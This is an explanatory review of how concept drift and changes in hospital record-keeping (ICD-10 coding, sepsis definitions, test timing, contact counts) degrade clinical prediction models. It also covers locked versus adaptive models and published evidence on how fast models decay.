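# Concept drift in hospital data and the safety of clinical models that update on it

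## What is drift, and what is an adaptive clinical model?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of an event, such as death on the ward or readmission within a month. Developers fit the model to past records, and hospitals then run it on new ones. By 2024, about seven in ten American hospitals had some kind of predictive model running in their electronic records. Drift is any change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, or in the outcomes it predicts. This need not break the software. The model keeps producing scores and clinicians may keep relying on them, which is why Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) write of "silent failures" in *dashi*, a paper on software for characterising such changes. One possible response to drift is an adaptive clinical model, whose parameters change after release based on newer records.

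The Epic Deterioration Index is a good example of how a clinical model turns patient data into an alert that staff act on. It was developed by Epic Systems, a large American maker of health-record software, and hundreds of hospitals use it to spot inpatients who are getting worse. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied its introduction on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. Nurses chart vital signs, the laboratory files results, and every 15 minutes the software collects 31 clinical measures from the record. It combines them into a score from 0 to 100 using ordinal logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. (Epic has kept the other details of the index private, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen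 Events*.) When the score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician receive an alert, hold a short structured huddle and work through a checklist of possible causes.

The index predicts whether a patient will need a rapid response team, be transferred to intensive care, have a cardiopulmonary arrest, or die in hospital. Before using it, Stanford tested it on 6,232 of its own patients, aiming for 6 to 18 hours of warning. It chose a threshold of 65 because precision and recall were both 20% there, meaning that one in five flagged patients deteriorated and one in five patients who deteriorated had been flagged.

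The outcome ends up in the hospital's data as well. Gallo and colleagues read transfers to intensive care from a change in the patient's recorded location, and took arrests and team calls from a registry that the hospital's quality staff maintain. (The alerts also seem to have prevented some of these events, roughly 10 per 100 patients near the threshold, with wide uncertainty, and that complicates any later attempt to learn from them.)

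So both ends of the chain depend on what people record and when. eCARTv5, a rival score, illustrates this in how it handles missing values. When any of its 97 inputs has no current value, it carries the most recent one forward, but for lactate and blood gases it does so for only 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* explains that these values change fast and that clinicians tend to order the tests only for patients who are already deteriorating. The presence of a lactate result is therefore a sign that a patient may be deteriorating. If a hospital began ordering lactate for everyone at admission, the presence of a result would no longer be such a sign.

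### What can shift

In this section, x is the set of inputs the model receives about a patient, and y is the outcome, 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. P(x) is the mix of patients, P(y) is how common the outcome is (its prevalence), and P(y|x) is the risk among patients with a given set of inputs. A prediction model estimates P(y|x).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same, as when a ward starts to admit older patients but an 80-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before. A shift in prevalence, also called prior shift or label shift, is a change in P(y). For example, when influenza arrives, a larger share of patients deteriorate, but those who do look much like the patients who deteriorated before. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), as when a new treatment means that patients with the same readings as last year's now do better. These definitions,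 though not the examples, come from Fernández-Narro and colleagues. A new definition of the outcome can also change P(y|x). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) discusses one such case, in which the criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction.

Covariate shift can make a model's predictions worse even though P(y|x), which the model estimates, has not changed. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) explain that the shift is harmless only if the model is right about patients who were rare or absent in its training data. A linear regression that happens to match the true relationship will extend correctly to an age group it was never fitted on, but a random forest, which averages many decision trees, can fit its training range very well and still predict poorly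 outside it.

The categories also run into one another more than the definitions suggest. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, reads

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

Suppose prevalence falls from 20% to 12% while sick and well patients each look the same as before. The overall odds of disease fall from 0.25 to about 0.136, so every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, about 0.55. Someone whose true risk was 50% now has a risk of about 35%, which means that P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the patient's data, has changed. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) uses a similar argument to conclude that the common distinction between "real" drift, which alters P(y|x), and "virtual" drift, which alters only how the inputs are distributed within each outcome group, is not essential in practice.

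It can be hard to tell from real hospital data why a model's performance has declined. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tested a model at Southampton General Hospital in England. The model predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will be admitted. When COVID-19 arrived, fewer people walked in, the average patient was older, and a larger share of attendances ended in admission. The model ranked patients slightly less well than before. The researchers found it difficult to tell whether more patients were now of the kinds the model had always predicted poorly, or whether the link between patients' characteristics and admission had changed.

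A change in record-keeping can alter both the observed inputs and the observed link from inputs to outcome, even if the patients and their true risks stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in when staff record information and what they record. Mayo Clinic had a similar problem with Control Tower, a model that uses 126 features to predict which inpatients need palliative care. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe an apparent gradual decline in troponin tests, which check for heart damage. The decline appeared because the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The model's troponin feature missed results filed under that code, so it counted some patients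 who had been tested as having no troponin result.

Papers on drift use terms inconsistently. Schlimmer and Granger coined "concept drift" in 1986, and many authors now use it for any change in the data over time. Hornung and colleagues use it this way and call a change in P(y|x) alone "pure label drift", whereas Fernández-Narro and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y). Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check the formula behind each term. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in P(y|x), is more useful in medicine because it distinguishes a hospital whose patients have changed from one where similar patients now have different outcomes. The word "drift" alone can cover any change in the data.

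### How drift unfolds

Žliobaitė sorts drift by its course over time. In sudden drift, one source of data replaces another at a single moment, such as the day a hospital switches to a new definition of sepsis. In gradual drift, the old and new sources coexist for a while, and a growing share of records comes from the new one. The pooled records of the four units that received Stanford's alert are an example. The alert reached the first unit in January 2021, the second in May and the other two in October, so for most of that year some patients had the new kind of care and some did not. Incremental drift consists of steps so small that they show only over a long period, as when a population ages. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, though not on a dependable date, as happens in hospitals with bad influenza seasons.

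Žliobaitė does not count random noise as drift, or seasonal changes that arrive on schedule, since a model can take the time of year as an input. Hornung and colleagues, following other authors, differ from Žliobaitė in how they separate two types of drift, calling it "incremental" if it keeps to one direction and "gradual" if it does not. The types can also overlap, since a change that looks sudden over ten years of records may look gradual over ten weeks. This matters for updating because someone has to decide how far back the training data should reach. Using only recent records suits a sudden change, but it leaves out the last influenza season just before the next one.

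### Ranking and risk

A drifting model can fail in discrimination or calibration, which need separate measures. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the c-statistic), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs.

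If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk, it predicts 200 events. If only 120 occur, the actual rate is 12%, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.6, and the model is badly calibrated for this group. The model might overestimate risk by the same proportion across the whole hospital, giving 10% to patients whose true risk is 6% and 50% to patients whose true risk is 30%. Every predicted risk would be wrong, but the patients' ranking would stay the same, so the AUROC would not change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

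Two summary measures capture the error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For the 1,000 patients it is 0.112, and it would have been 0.106 if the model had predicted 12%. Expected calibration error sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed rates, weighting each group by its size. With the 1,000 patients as a single group, it is 0.08. The Brier score also depends on prevalence, so changes from year to year need careful interpretation. Average precision, a measure popular in machine learning, has the same limitation. At Southampton, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826 during the pandemic while average precision rose, because a larger share of patients were admitted.

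Treatment decisions often depend more on the size of a patient's predicted risk than on how patients rank, because guidelines and alerts use fixed cutoffs. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Choosing by AUROC alone would have favored NICE Framingham, which was the worse model because it overestimated risk. At the usual cutoff of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

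The same gap can develop over time within a single model. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) write that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually an implicit one. They describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. By the end of that period, it predicted an average mortality of 7.6% when the observed figure was 2.8%, though its ranking of patients by risk showed no systematic decline.

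### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps its parameters after release. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition, which requires that a locked model "provides the same result each time the same input is applied to it". Adaptive models are defined more loosely. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose behaviour may change after deployment, whether through continuous learning, recalibration or scheduled updates.

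How much changes is one difference between them. Recalibration leaves the inner parameters alone and adjusts the output, typically with

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1−p)). With b at 1 and a at about −0.61, the 20% of the example becomes 12%. As long as b is positive the order of patients stays the same, so recalibration can repair inflated risks but cannot improve a poor ranking. Retraining refits the parameters themselves on newer data, and the ranking can then change, for better or worse.

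The other difference is what triggers the change. Under scheduled retraining, developers refit the model at fixed intervals whether or not anything seems wrong. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' heart surgery risk models, which *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* describes as periodically re-estimated, are a version of this. Alarm-triggered retraining starts only when a monitor detects a change in the inputs or the errors, so it misses any change the monitor misses. If the monitor tracks errors, detection is also held up by the label delay, the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome enters the record. In continuous online learning, the parameters change as new records arrive. As *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* notes, this happens without controlled version releases, so there is never a finished version to test before the model is used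 on patients.

The central difficulty with clinical models that update is that both locking and updating them carry risks. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that locking a model keeps out harmful updates but leaves it to decay as its setting changes. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that locked algorithms are not inherently safer and may do more harm than adaptive ones once their training data are out of date. But the evidence for a model applies only to the version that was tested. Lee and colleagues observe that device regulation developed around products that a manufacturer could validate at a single point in time. Developers are now unsure whether even a routine recalibration counts as maintenance or as a modification that needs fresh review.

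At Stanford, the check on 6,232 patients, the 20% precision and the cutoff of 65 all describe one set of parameters in one period. If the parameters stay fixed, the risk that a score of 65 represents may slowly change as the patients and their care change. Refitting the parameters may change that risk overnight, and the earlier check would no longer apply to the model that sends the alerts.

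## What changes in hospital records?

The inputs to a deterioration score can change because the patients on the ward are different, because staff or software record the same facts differently, or because patients interact with the hospital more or less often. Interaction frequency is how often a patient visits, has a test or a set of vital signs taken, or otherwise adds an entry to the record. Several of these changes usually happen together, and the model receives only their combined result.

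### Patients and their treatment

The simplest change is an aging population, a slow covariate shift that need not harm a model that already estimates older patients' risks correctly. A change in the catchment area is harder to handle. When a neighboring hospital closes, its patients may differ in age, income and illness from those in the training data, and they also arrive without a local history. An input such as "admissions in the past year" is then zero even for someone who spent a month of that year in the other hospital. The model's inputs therefore shift partly because the population has changed and partly because the old records are elsewhere.

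An epidemic can change the mix of patients within days, as people with the new disease arrive and others stay away. Walk-in patients stayed away at Southampton, for example.

New treatments can cause concept drift by lowering the risk of patients with given readings, and they can also change a model's inputs, which often include prescriptions. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* (Mroz, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 350,008 Cleveland Clinic patients to predict whether their blood pressure would be under control within 12 months. Between 2015 and 2022, the share of prescriptions for the combination of amlodipine, lisinopril and metoprolol succinate slowly rose, while the share for hydrochlorothiazide with lisinopril fell. In one version of the model, a different three-drug combination contributed almost as much to the predictions as the patient's highest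 systolic pressure. If doctors keep a combination for stubborn cases, a prescription for it is a sign that control will be difficult. It becomes a much weaker sign once they begin giving the combination to newly diagnosed patients, even if the drugs work exactly as before.

Prescribing changes faster in some places than in others. Opioid prescribing rose at different rates across practices and patient groups between 2005 and 2012, according to research that Agniel, Kohane and Weber cite in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018). A model shared by many hospitals may therefore go out of date sooner in some of them.

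### Codes, definitions and software

Diagnosis codes can change overnight without any change in the patients. In October 2015, the United States moved from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10), and the number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Few models use so many codes directly. Software called a grouper first maps the codes to a smaller set of categories, such as "heart attack", which the models use as inputs.

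Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, tracked diagnostic categories in the insurance claims of more than 18 million Americans under 65. They fitted a seasonally adjusted linear trend to each category's monthly prevalence from 2010 to 2017, allowing its level and slope to change in October 2015, when the US switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. In two widely used classification systems, the prevalence of about 16% of categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. In the system that the Department of Health and Human Services uses, the recorded prevalence of heart attacks rose by 131.5% and that of diabetes with chronic complications by 92.4%, while that of completed pregnancies with complications fell by 54.5%.

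Ellis and colleagues traced most of the sudden doubling in Americans' recorded heart attacks to the grouper, which in 2015 began to place a common type, the non-ST-elevation infarction, in its heart attack category. The age and sex of the insured population barely changed, and the broad chapters of the World Health Organization's classification showed no jump of that size. Another grouper, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, already placed these infarctions in its heart attack category, which showed no meaningful change. If two models had used the same claims but different groupers, only the one using the first grouper would have had a sudden shift in this input.

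The diabetes figures have a similar explanation. Under ICD-9, a coder could enter diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the patient would not necessarily count as having a complication. ICD-10 has a single code for the pair, which the government's grouper counts as a complication. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by about 25 patients per 10,000 insured people, and diabetes without complications fell by about 22, which suggests that much of the change came from classifying the same patients differently.

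Conversion tables can't fully make the old and new codes match, because only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one counterpart. The size of the problem varies with the data and the categories. Among Medicare inpatients, the sudden changes in one set of diseases ranged from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heart rhythms to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*.

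The outcome label often comes from codes too. If a model used blood pressure and age to predict a coded heart attack, the switch would have changed its label but not its inputs. If it also used the diabetes categories, the label and some of its inputs would have changed in the same month.

Replacing the record software can remove a model's inputs. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied one such replacement in MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital moved from the CareVue system to MetaVision, which stored every clinical measurement in new tables under new names. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a model that used item 211 had no heart rate for patients after the switch. Nestor and colleagues merged 181 raw items into 68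 clinical groups, so that both heart rate items fed a single input. Merging loses some detail. For example, their glucose group averages finger-stick readings with laboratory ones, so a later shift from one method to the other would be hard to notice.

Repairs can also shift the data. The Mayo Clinic team logged a shift in the scores of its Control Tower model after linking the missing troponin code to the model's troponin feature in July 2021. Faust and colleagues also report that a restructured table of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries in November 2022. Unlike a broken query, an unrecognized code produces no error and makes tested patients look untested.

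Billing changes records more gradually. Doctors may choose a code partly for what an insurer will pay. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening led to a large rise in new diagnoses. Some of those patients presumably had depression all along. If a model used that diagnosis as an input, the same code would then have covered a different group of patients, probably with milder depression.

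Ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are a newer influence on records. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, describes how vendors increasingly sell them as a way to raise revenue through more intensive coding. But *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* reports depression codes in only 9% of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 12% of visits without any scribe after the tool's introduction and 11% before it. Antidepressant prescriptions did not differ significantly. This suggests that documentation may have changed more than treatment did, although the comparison can't establish that the scribes caused the difference in coding.

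The outcome can also change because experts redefine the disease, as they did with sepsis. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria* explains that under the 1992 criteria, a patient with a suspected or proven infection had sepsis if they showed at least two signs of systemic inflammation. The next version, Sepsis-2, still started from inflammation. Sepsis-3, from 2016, instead requires a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores dysfunction in six organ systems. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on the old criteria are predicting a condition that clinical consensus has discarded.

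How much the label changes depends on the patients. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* found that dropping the inflammation criteria had little effect on how many patients counted as having sepsis, because most patients with organ failure also had signs of inflammation. But in *Comparative Analyses of the Impact of Different Criteria for Sepsis Diagnosis*, 125 of 129 patients with a brain hemorrhage and an infection met the 1992 criteria for sepsis and only 60 met the Sepsis-3 criteria, perhaps because a brain hemorrhage can itself cause signs of inflammation.

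The definition of sepsis is still changing. An updated version of the score used to diagnose it, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new versions to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection. Both gave the same result for about 90% of patients. But 6.8% had sepsis only under the new score and 3.5% only under the old one, so the share with sepsis rose from 48.7% to 52.0%. Some of the differences came from small changes in the scoring rules. A low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, now adds 2 points instead of 3, and the thresholds for urine output now depend on body weight. Among patients with sepsis under both versions, 23% met the new criteria earlier than the old ones and 16% met them later. For a model meant to warn of sepsis six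 hours ahead, these shifts change which readings count as coming before its onset.

Trends in diagnosis codes and clinical measurements can move in opposite directions. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 when identified from clinical data, but fell by 2.9% and 4.0% a year under two methods that relied on diagnosis codes. *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia* reports that coded sepsis roughly doubled, from 55.1 to 111.4 per 10,000 hospital stays. Without clinical data for comparison, it is unclear how much of that rise was real.

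Even a label based on clinical measurements depends on what staff chose to measure. When a patient had no value for part of the SOFA score, Zhu and colleagues followed the scoring rules and counted that part as zero. A hospital that orders more blood tests may find more sepsis in otherwise identical patients, because the tests reveal organ failure that another hospital would miss.

### How often patients and staff add to the record

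Sicker patients have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthetic care. It compared healthy patients with those in class 4 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, which denotes severe, life-threatening disease. The class 4 patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many with medication orders.

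A test order carries information because a clinician usually has a reason for it, such as a patient's color, a relative's worry or a bad feeling about the case. The model's inputs may not include that reason, but they do include the order and its time.

Agniel and colleagues measured how well laboratory test orders predict survival. They took 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals, randomly selected one result per patient for each of 272 tests, and predicted whether the patient would be alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. The order was associated with worse survival for 211 of these tests and better survival for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at those hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

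They then compared each test's result with its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same type. For 174 tests, the result or its timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and in 118 of these, timing predicted survival better than the result did. Survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., compared with 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well. The difference between inpatients and outpatients explained only part of the pattern. Each prediction used only one type of test, though, so timing might add much less to a model that already has a full panel of results.

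What a test's timing indicates about a patient also depends on local routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that hospital staff routinely take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for rounds three or four hours later. If a hospital moved this collection from 6 a.m. to 4 a.m., many stable patients would be tested at 4 a.m., and a test at that hour would no longer distinguish sick patients from stable ones. The same review describes an apparent daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that arose at least partly because sicker patients were sampled more often.

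Developers often deliberately give models this information. For each of the 181 measurements in their raw data, Nestor and colleagues supplied the value, a marker for whether staff had measured it that hour, and the time since the last measurement. Two thirds of the 543 inputs therefore describe how the data were recorded rather than the patient's condition. Leaving those inputs out does not entirely remove this information. If software fills gaps by repeating the last value, a patient who is not retested has a long run of identical numbers, which a flexible model can use as a sign that staff were not worried.

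The meaning of charting frequency can change in the same way. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. If a ward started charting everyone every four hours instead of every eight, frequent readings would no longer indicate that a nurse was concerned. MIMIC-III has an unexplained change of this sort in 2004, when staff suddenly began recording one blood pressure item more often, four years before the software changed.

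Clinical practice can differ even between days of the same week. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* looked at the first 24 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III. Patients who arrived at the weekend and went on to do well had fewer tests than similar patients who arrived on weekdays. A patient could therefore have few tests because they are in little danger or because the laboratory has fewer staff.

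Visits and messages raise the same problem over longer periods. In a study of Western Australian emergency departments, the time since a patient's last visit was one of the inputs that drifted. American cancer specialists received an average of 13.4 patient-initiated messages a week in 2022, up from 10.0 in 2019, according to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*. Message volumes can also fall for reasons unrelated to health. In *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use*, a study of outpatient clinics in Ontario, they dropped in dermatology and rheumatology after both departments stopped letting patients start a conversation with their physician.

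### One patient, more contacts

Many models use counts of a patient's contacts with the health system as inputs. Mroz and colleagues, for example, turned about nine million outpatient encounters that were not explicitly for hypertension into inputs such as the number of primary care visits. An increase in such a count can raise a patient's predicted risk even if the patient's health has not changed.

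Take a logistic model that includes log(1 + contacts) with a coefficient of 0.5. A patient has 3 recorded contacts and a predicted risk of 10%, which is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The hospital then begins to count portal messages as contacts, and the patient's total becomes 7. The input rises from log 4 to log 8, a difference of log 2, or 0.693. Half of that, 0.347, is added to the log-odds:

new odds = 0.111 × e^0.347 = 0.111 × 1.414 = 0.157

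new risk = 0.157 / 1.157 = 13.6%.

If the hospital's alert fires at 12%, this patient now triggers it.

Portal messages add contacts only for patients who use the portal. An equally sick patient who telephones instead stays at a predicted risk of 10% and now ranks below the patient who sends messages. If 1 + contacts had doubled for everyone, all patients' odds would have risen by the same factor, so their ranking would not have changed and recalibration could have corrected the risks.

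Risk estimates also depend on the unit being counted. *Taming the In-Basket* analyzed 342,990 messages at a group of internal medicine clinics, including some between staff. The messages belonged to 87,504 portal encounters with 31,510 patients, an average of 10.9 messages or 2.8 encounters per patient. In the example, switching the count from encounters to messages would raise the risk for a patient with these averages from 10% to about 16.5%.

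The new rule also changes the actual risk at a given count. Suppose that patients with 7 contacts under the old rule had a risk of 13.6%, and that none of them send messages, so their count stays at 7. An equal number of patients with a risk of 10% now reach 7 because their messages are counted. The average risk among patients with 7 recorded contacts falls to 11.8%. P(y|x) has changed, so this is concept drift in the strict sense, although nobody's health or treatment is different.

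### Separating patients from recording

The cause of a change in real records is often unclear. Seidi, Roy and Das (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers*, compared vital signs from 2008–2010 with those from 2020–2022 in MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. They took the average reading for each intensive care stay and removed extreme values. Mean heart rate fell from 84.9 to 83.9 beats per minute, and mean respiratory rate rose from 19.3 to 19.4 breaths per minute. Both differences were statistically significant, but with more than 40,000 stays, even tiny differences can be significant.

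The spread of respiratory rates changed much more. Their standard deviation fell from 5.7 to 4.2, so an average rate of 25 was one standard deviation above the mean in the earlier period and 1.3 above it in the later one. Seidi and colleagues suggest a change in charting or in the mix of patients, and the figures fit either. The spread would narrow if a unit admitted fewer patients with very fast or slow breathing. It would also narrow if staff took more readings per stay, because an average of many readings tends to vary less than an average of a few.

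The Cleveland Clinic data are similarly ambiguous. The average C-reactive protein result, a marker of inflammation, rose by 60% over about seven years, and average creatinine, a marker of kidney function, rose by more than 6%. Mroz and colleagues read this as a significant decline in the health of their hypertension patients. That may be right, but the averages include only patients whom someone decided to test. For example, if a clinic runs 800 routine C-reactive protein tests with an average result of 5 mg/L, and 200 tests on ill patients with an average of 50 mg/L, the overall average is 14 mg/L. If doctors then halve the routine tests and no patient becomes sicker, the average still rises to 20 mg/L, an increase of 43%.

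*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* distinguishes X, everything staff could have measured, from X*, what they did measure. O is which measurements they took, and E is the time since the previous encounter. If only the pattern of O and E changes, the patients, P(X), stay the same, and so does the risk for a patient with given health and care, P(Y|X, E, O). The distribution of recorded values, P(X*), can still change, because X* depends on which measurements staff took. The risk given those recorded values, P(Y|X*), can also change, because the same values now come from a different mix of patients.

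A model that learns only from X* and Y cannot directly identify the cause of a change in the data. In the contact example, the input is 7 whether the patient made four more visits or sent four messages. Later outcomes would show that the model now overestimates risk at 7 contacts, but better treatment for those patients could produce the same error.

Telling these explanations apart requires information from outside the model. For the ICD-10 switch, Ellis and colleagues had the date of the change, stable population figures, a second grouper and the coding guidance. The Hong Kong researchers could compare the codes with clinical measurements. For a count of contacts, a hospital could keep visits and messages as separate inputs, or at least record the date the counting rule changed.

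Some developers try to avoid the problem by discarding information about timing and missing tests, which they consider too changeable to rely on. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* argues against this. Its neural network predicts when the next tests will happen and which ones they will be, as well as how long the patient will survive. In an experiment that moved models from weekday to weekend patients, those that ignored the recording process made worse predictions and transferred less well. But the experiment used a single hospital, and the difference between its weekdays and weekends is probably mild compared with a change of record system. The mathematical argument for the network's robustness assumes very small changes in the recording process, so it doesn't cover a change as large as replacing item 211 with item 220045.

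## How much do clinical models degrade over time?

Published results range from no significant change in AUROC over four years to a loss of 0.25 within 18 months. The studies differ in what they predict, how long they follow a model and whether they test it on old records or in live use, so an average of their results would mean little. They agree more closely that a model's calibration usually worsens sooner than its discrimination.

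### The 91% figure

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports that models degraded as they aged in 91% of 128 pairs, each combining one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. People who say that most models decay often cite this figure. The team simulated thousands of deployments, each time training a model on a year of data up to a random date, testing it on data from a later date, and dividing the new error by the error at the time of training. The paper does not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation.

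Only four of the 32 datasets concern patients. They come from outpatient facilities at one hospital, and the models predict how long patients will wait for an examination, not illness or death. Of the other datasets, 15 concern flight delays at American airports, 11 concern share prices and two concern the weather in Basel. Hospital data account for 16 of the 128 pairs, and the other 112 come from outside the hospital. About 116 pairs degraded in total, so as few as about four of the hospital pairs may have degraded.

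Some of the models stayed accurate for years, including one that used the hospital data. On another dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of good predictions, while a linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate. How fast a model degrades therefore depends partly on the type of model.

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) tested 1,010 prediction tasks, built from 242 health outcomes, for shifts between 2015 and 2020. Only 9.7% of the tasks had shifted for the population as a whole, but 93.0% had shifted for at least one subgroup that the study's algorithm found. A stable overall result can therefore hide a shift in a subgroup. The higher figure does not mean that most patients received worse predictions, because the algorithm looks for affected patients and the groups it finds may be small.

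### Models that lost accuracy

The steepest decline was in models that predict antibiotic resistance from laboratory data. Hospitals often identify bacteria with a mass spectrometer, which records the pattern of proteins in a sample. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* (Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues, 2025) used these patterns to predict which antibiotics the bacteria would resist, a day earlier than the usual test. The models were trained on samples that University Hospital Münster in Germany collected in 2023, then tested on samples from each of the next three six-month periods. Performance fell within 6 to 12 months. Within 18 months, AUROC had fallen by 0.10 for oxacillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, by 0.19 for ciprofloxacin resistance in *Escherichia coli*, and by 0.25 for piperacillin-tazobactam resistance in *Klebsiella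 pneumoniae*. The best models for these three tasks had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on samples from the same period as their training data, so a loss of 0.25 leaves a model not far above chance.

Most resistance rates stayed nearly the same, which suggests that the link between the protein patterns and resistance had changed. Wiesmann and colleagues suspect that the bacteria themselves changed. A model with 6,000 inputs may learn to recognize the strains that happen to be circulating, and then fail when other strains carry the same resistance. Its decay is a poor guide to how quickly a model that predicts death from age and kidney function would decay.

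COVID-19 was a test of sudden change. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models to predict death in hospital after surgery, using 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019 at a German university hospital. The models' average AUROC was 0.92 on patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 on patients from April and May, during the first wave. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in both periods, so a change in prevalence does not explain the fall.

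But only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the pandemic group died. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.05 by the usual formula, which is as large as the drop. Kagerbauer and colleagues report a highly significant decline because they compared the results of 269 models before and during the pandemic, but all 269 were tested on the same 22 deaths. The comparison shows that the models as a group did worse on these patients, but a different 22 deaths might have produced a much smaller decline.

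Sudden events also affect models that predict missed appointments. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded 2.9 million predictions from Epic's no-show model at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York between May and December 2025. The model's AUROC was 0.646 overall and up to 0.084 lower during severe weather, when more patients than usual missed appointments. That drop was temporary, so it is little evidence of whether the model was aging. The low overall AUROC doesn't show decay either, because the model may never have done better at Mount Sinai. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, cites a review in which no-show models had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95, but those were other models in other places.

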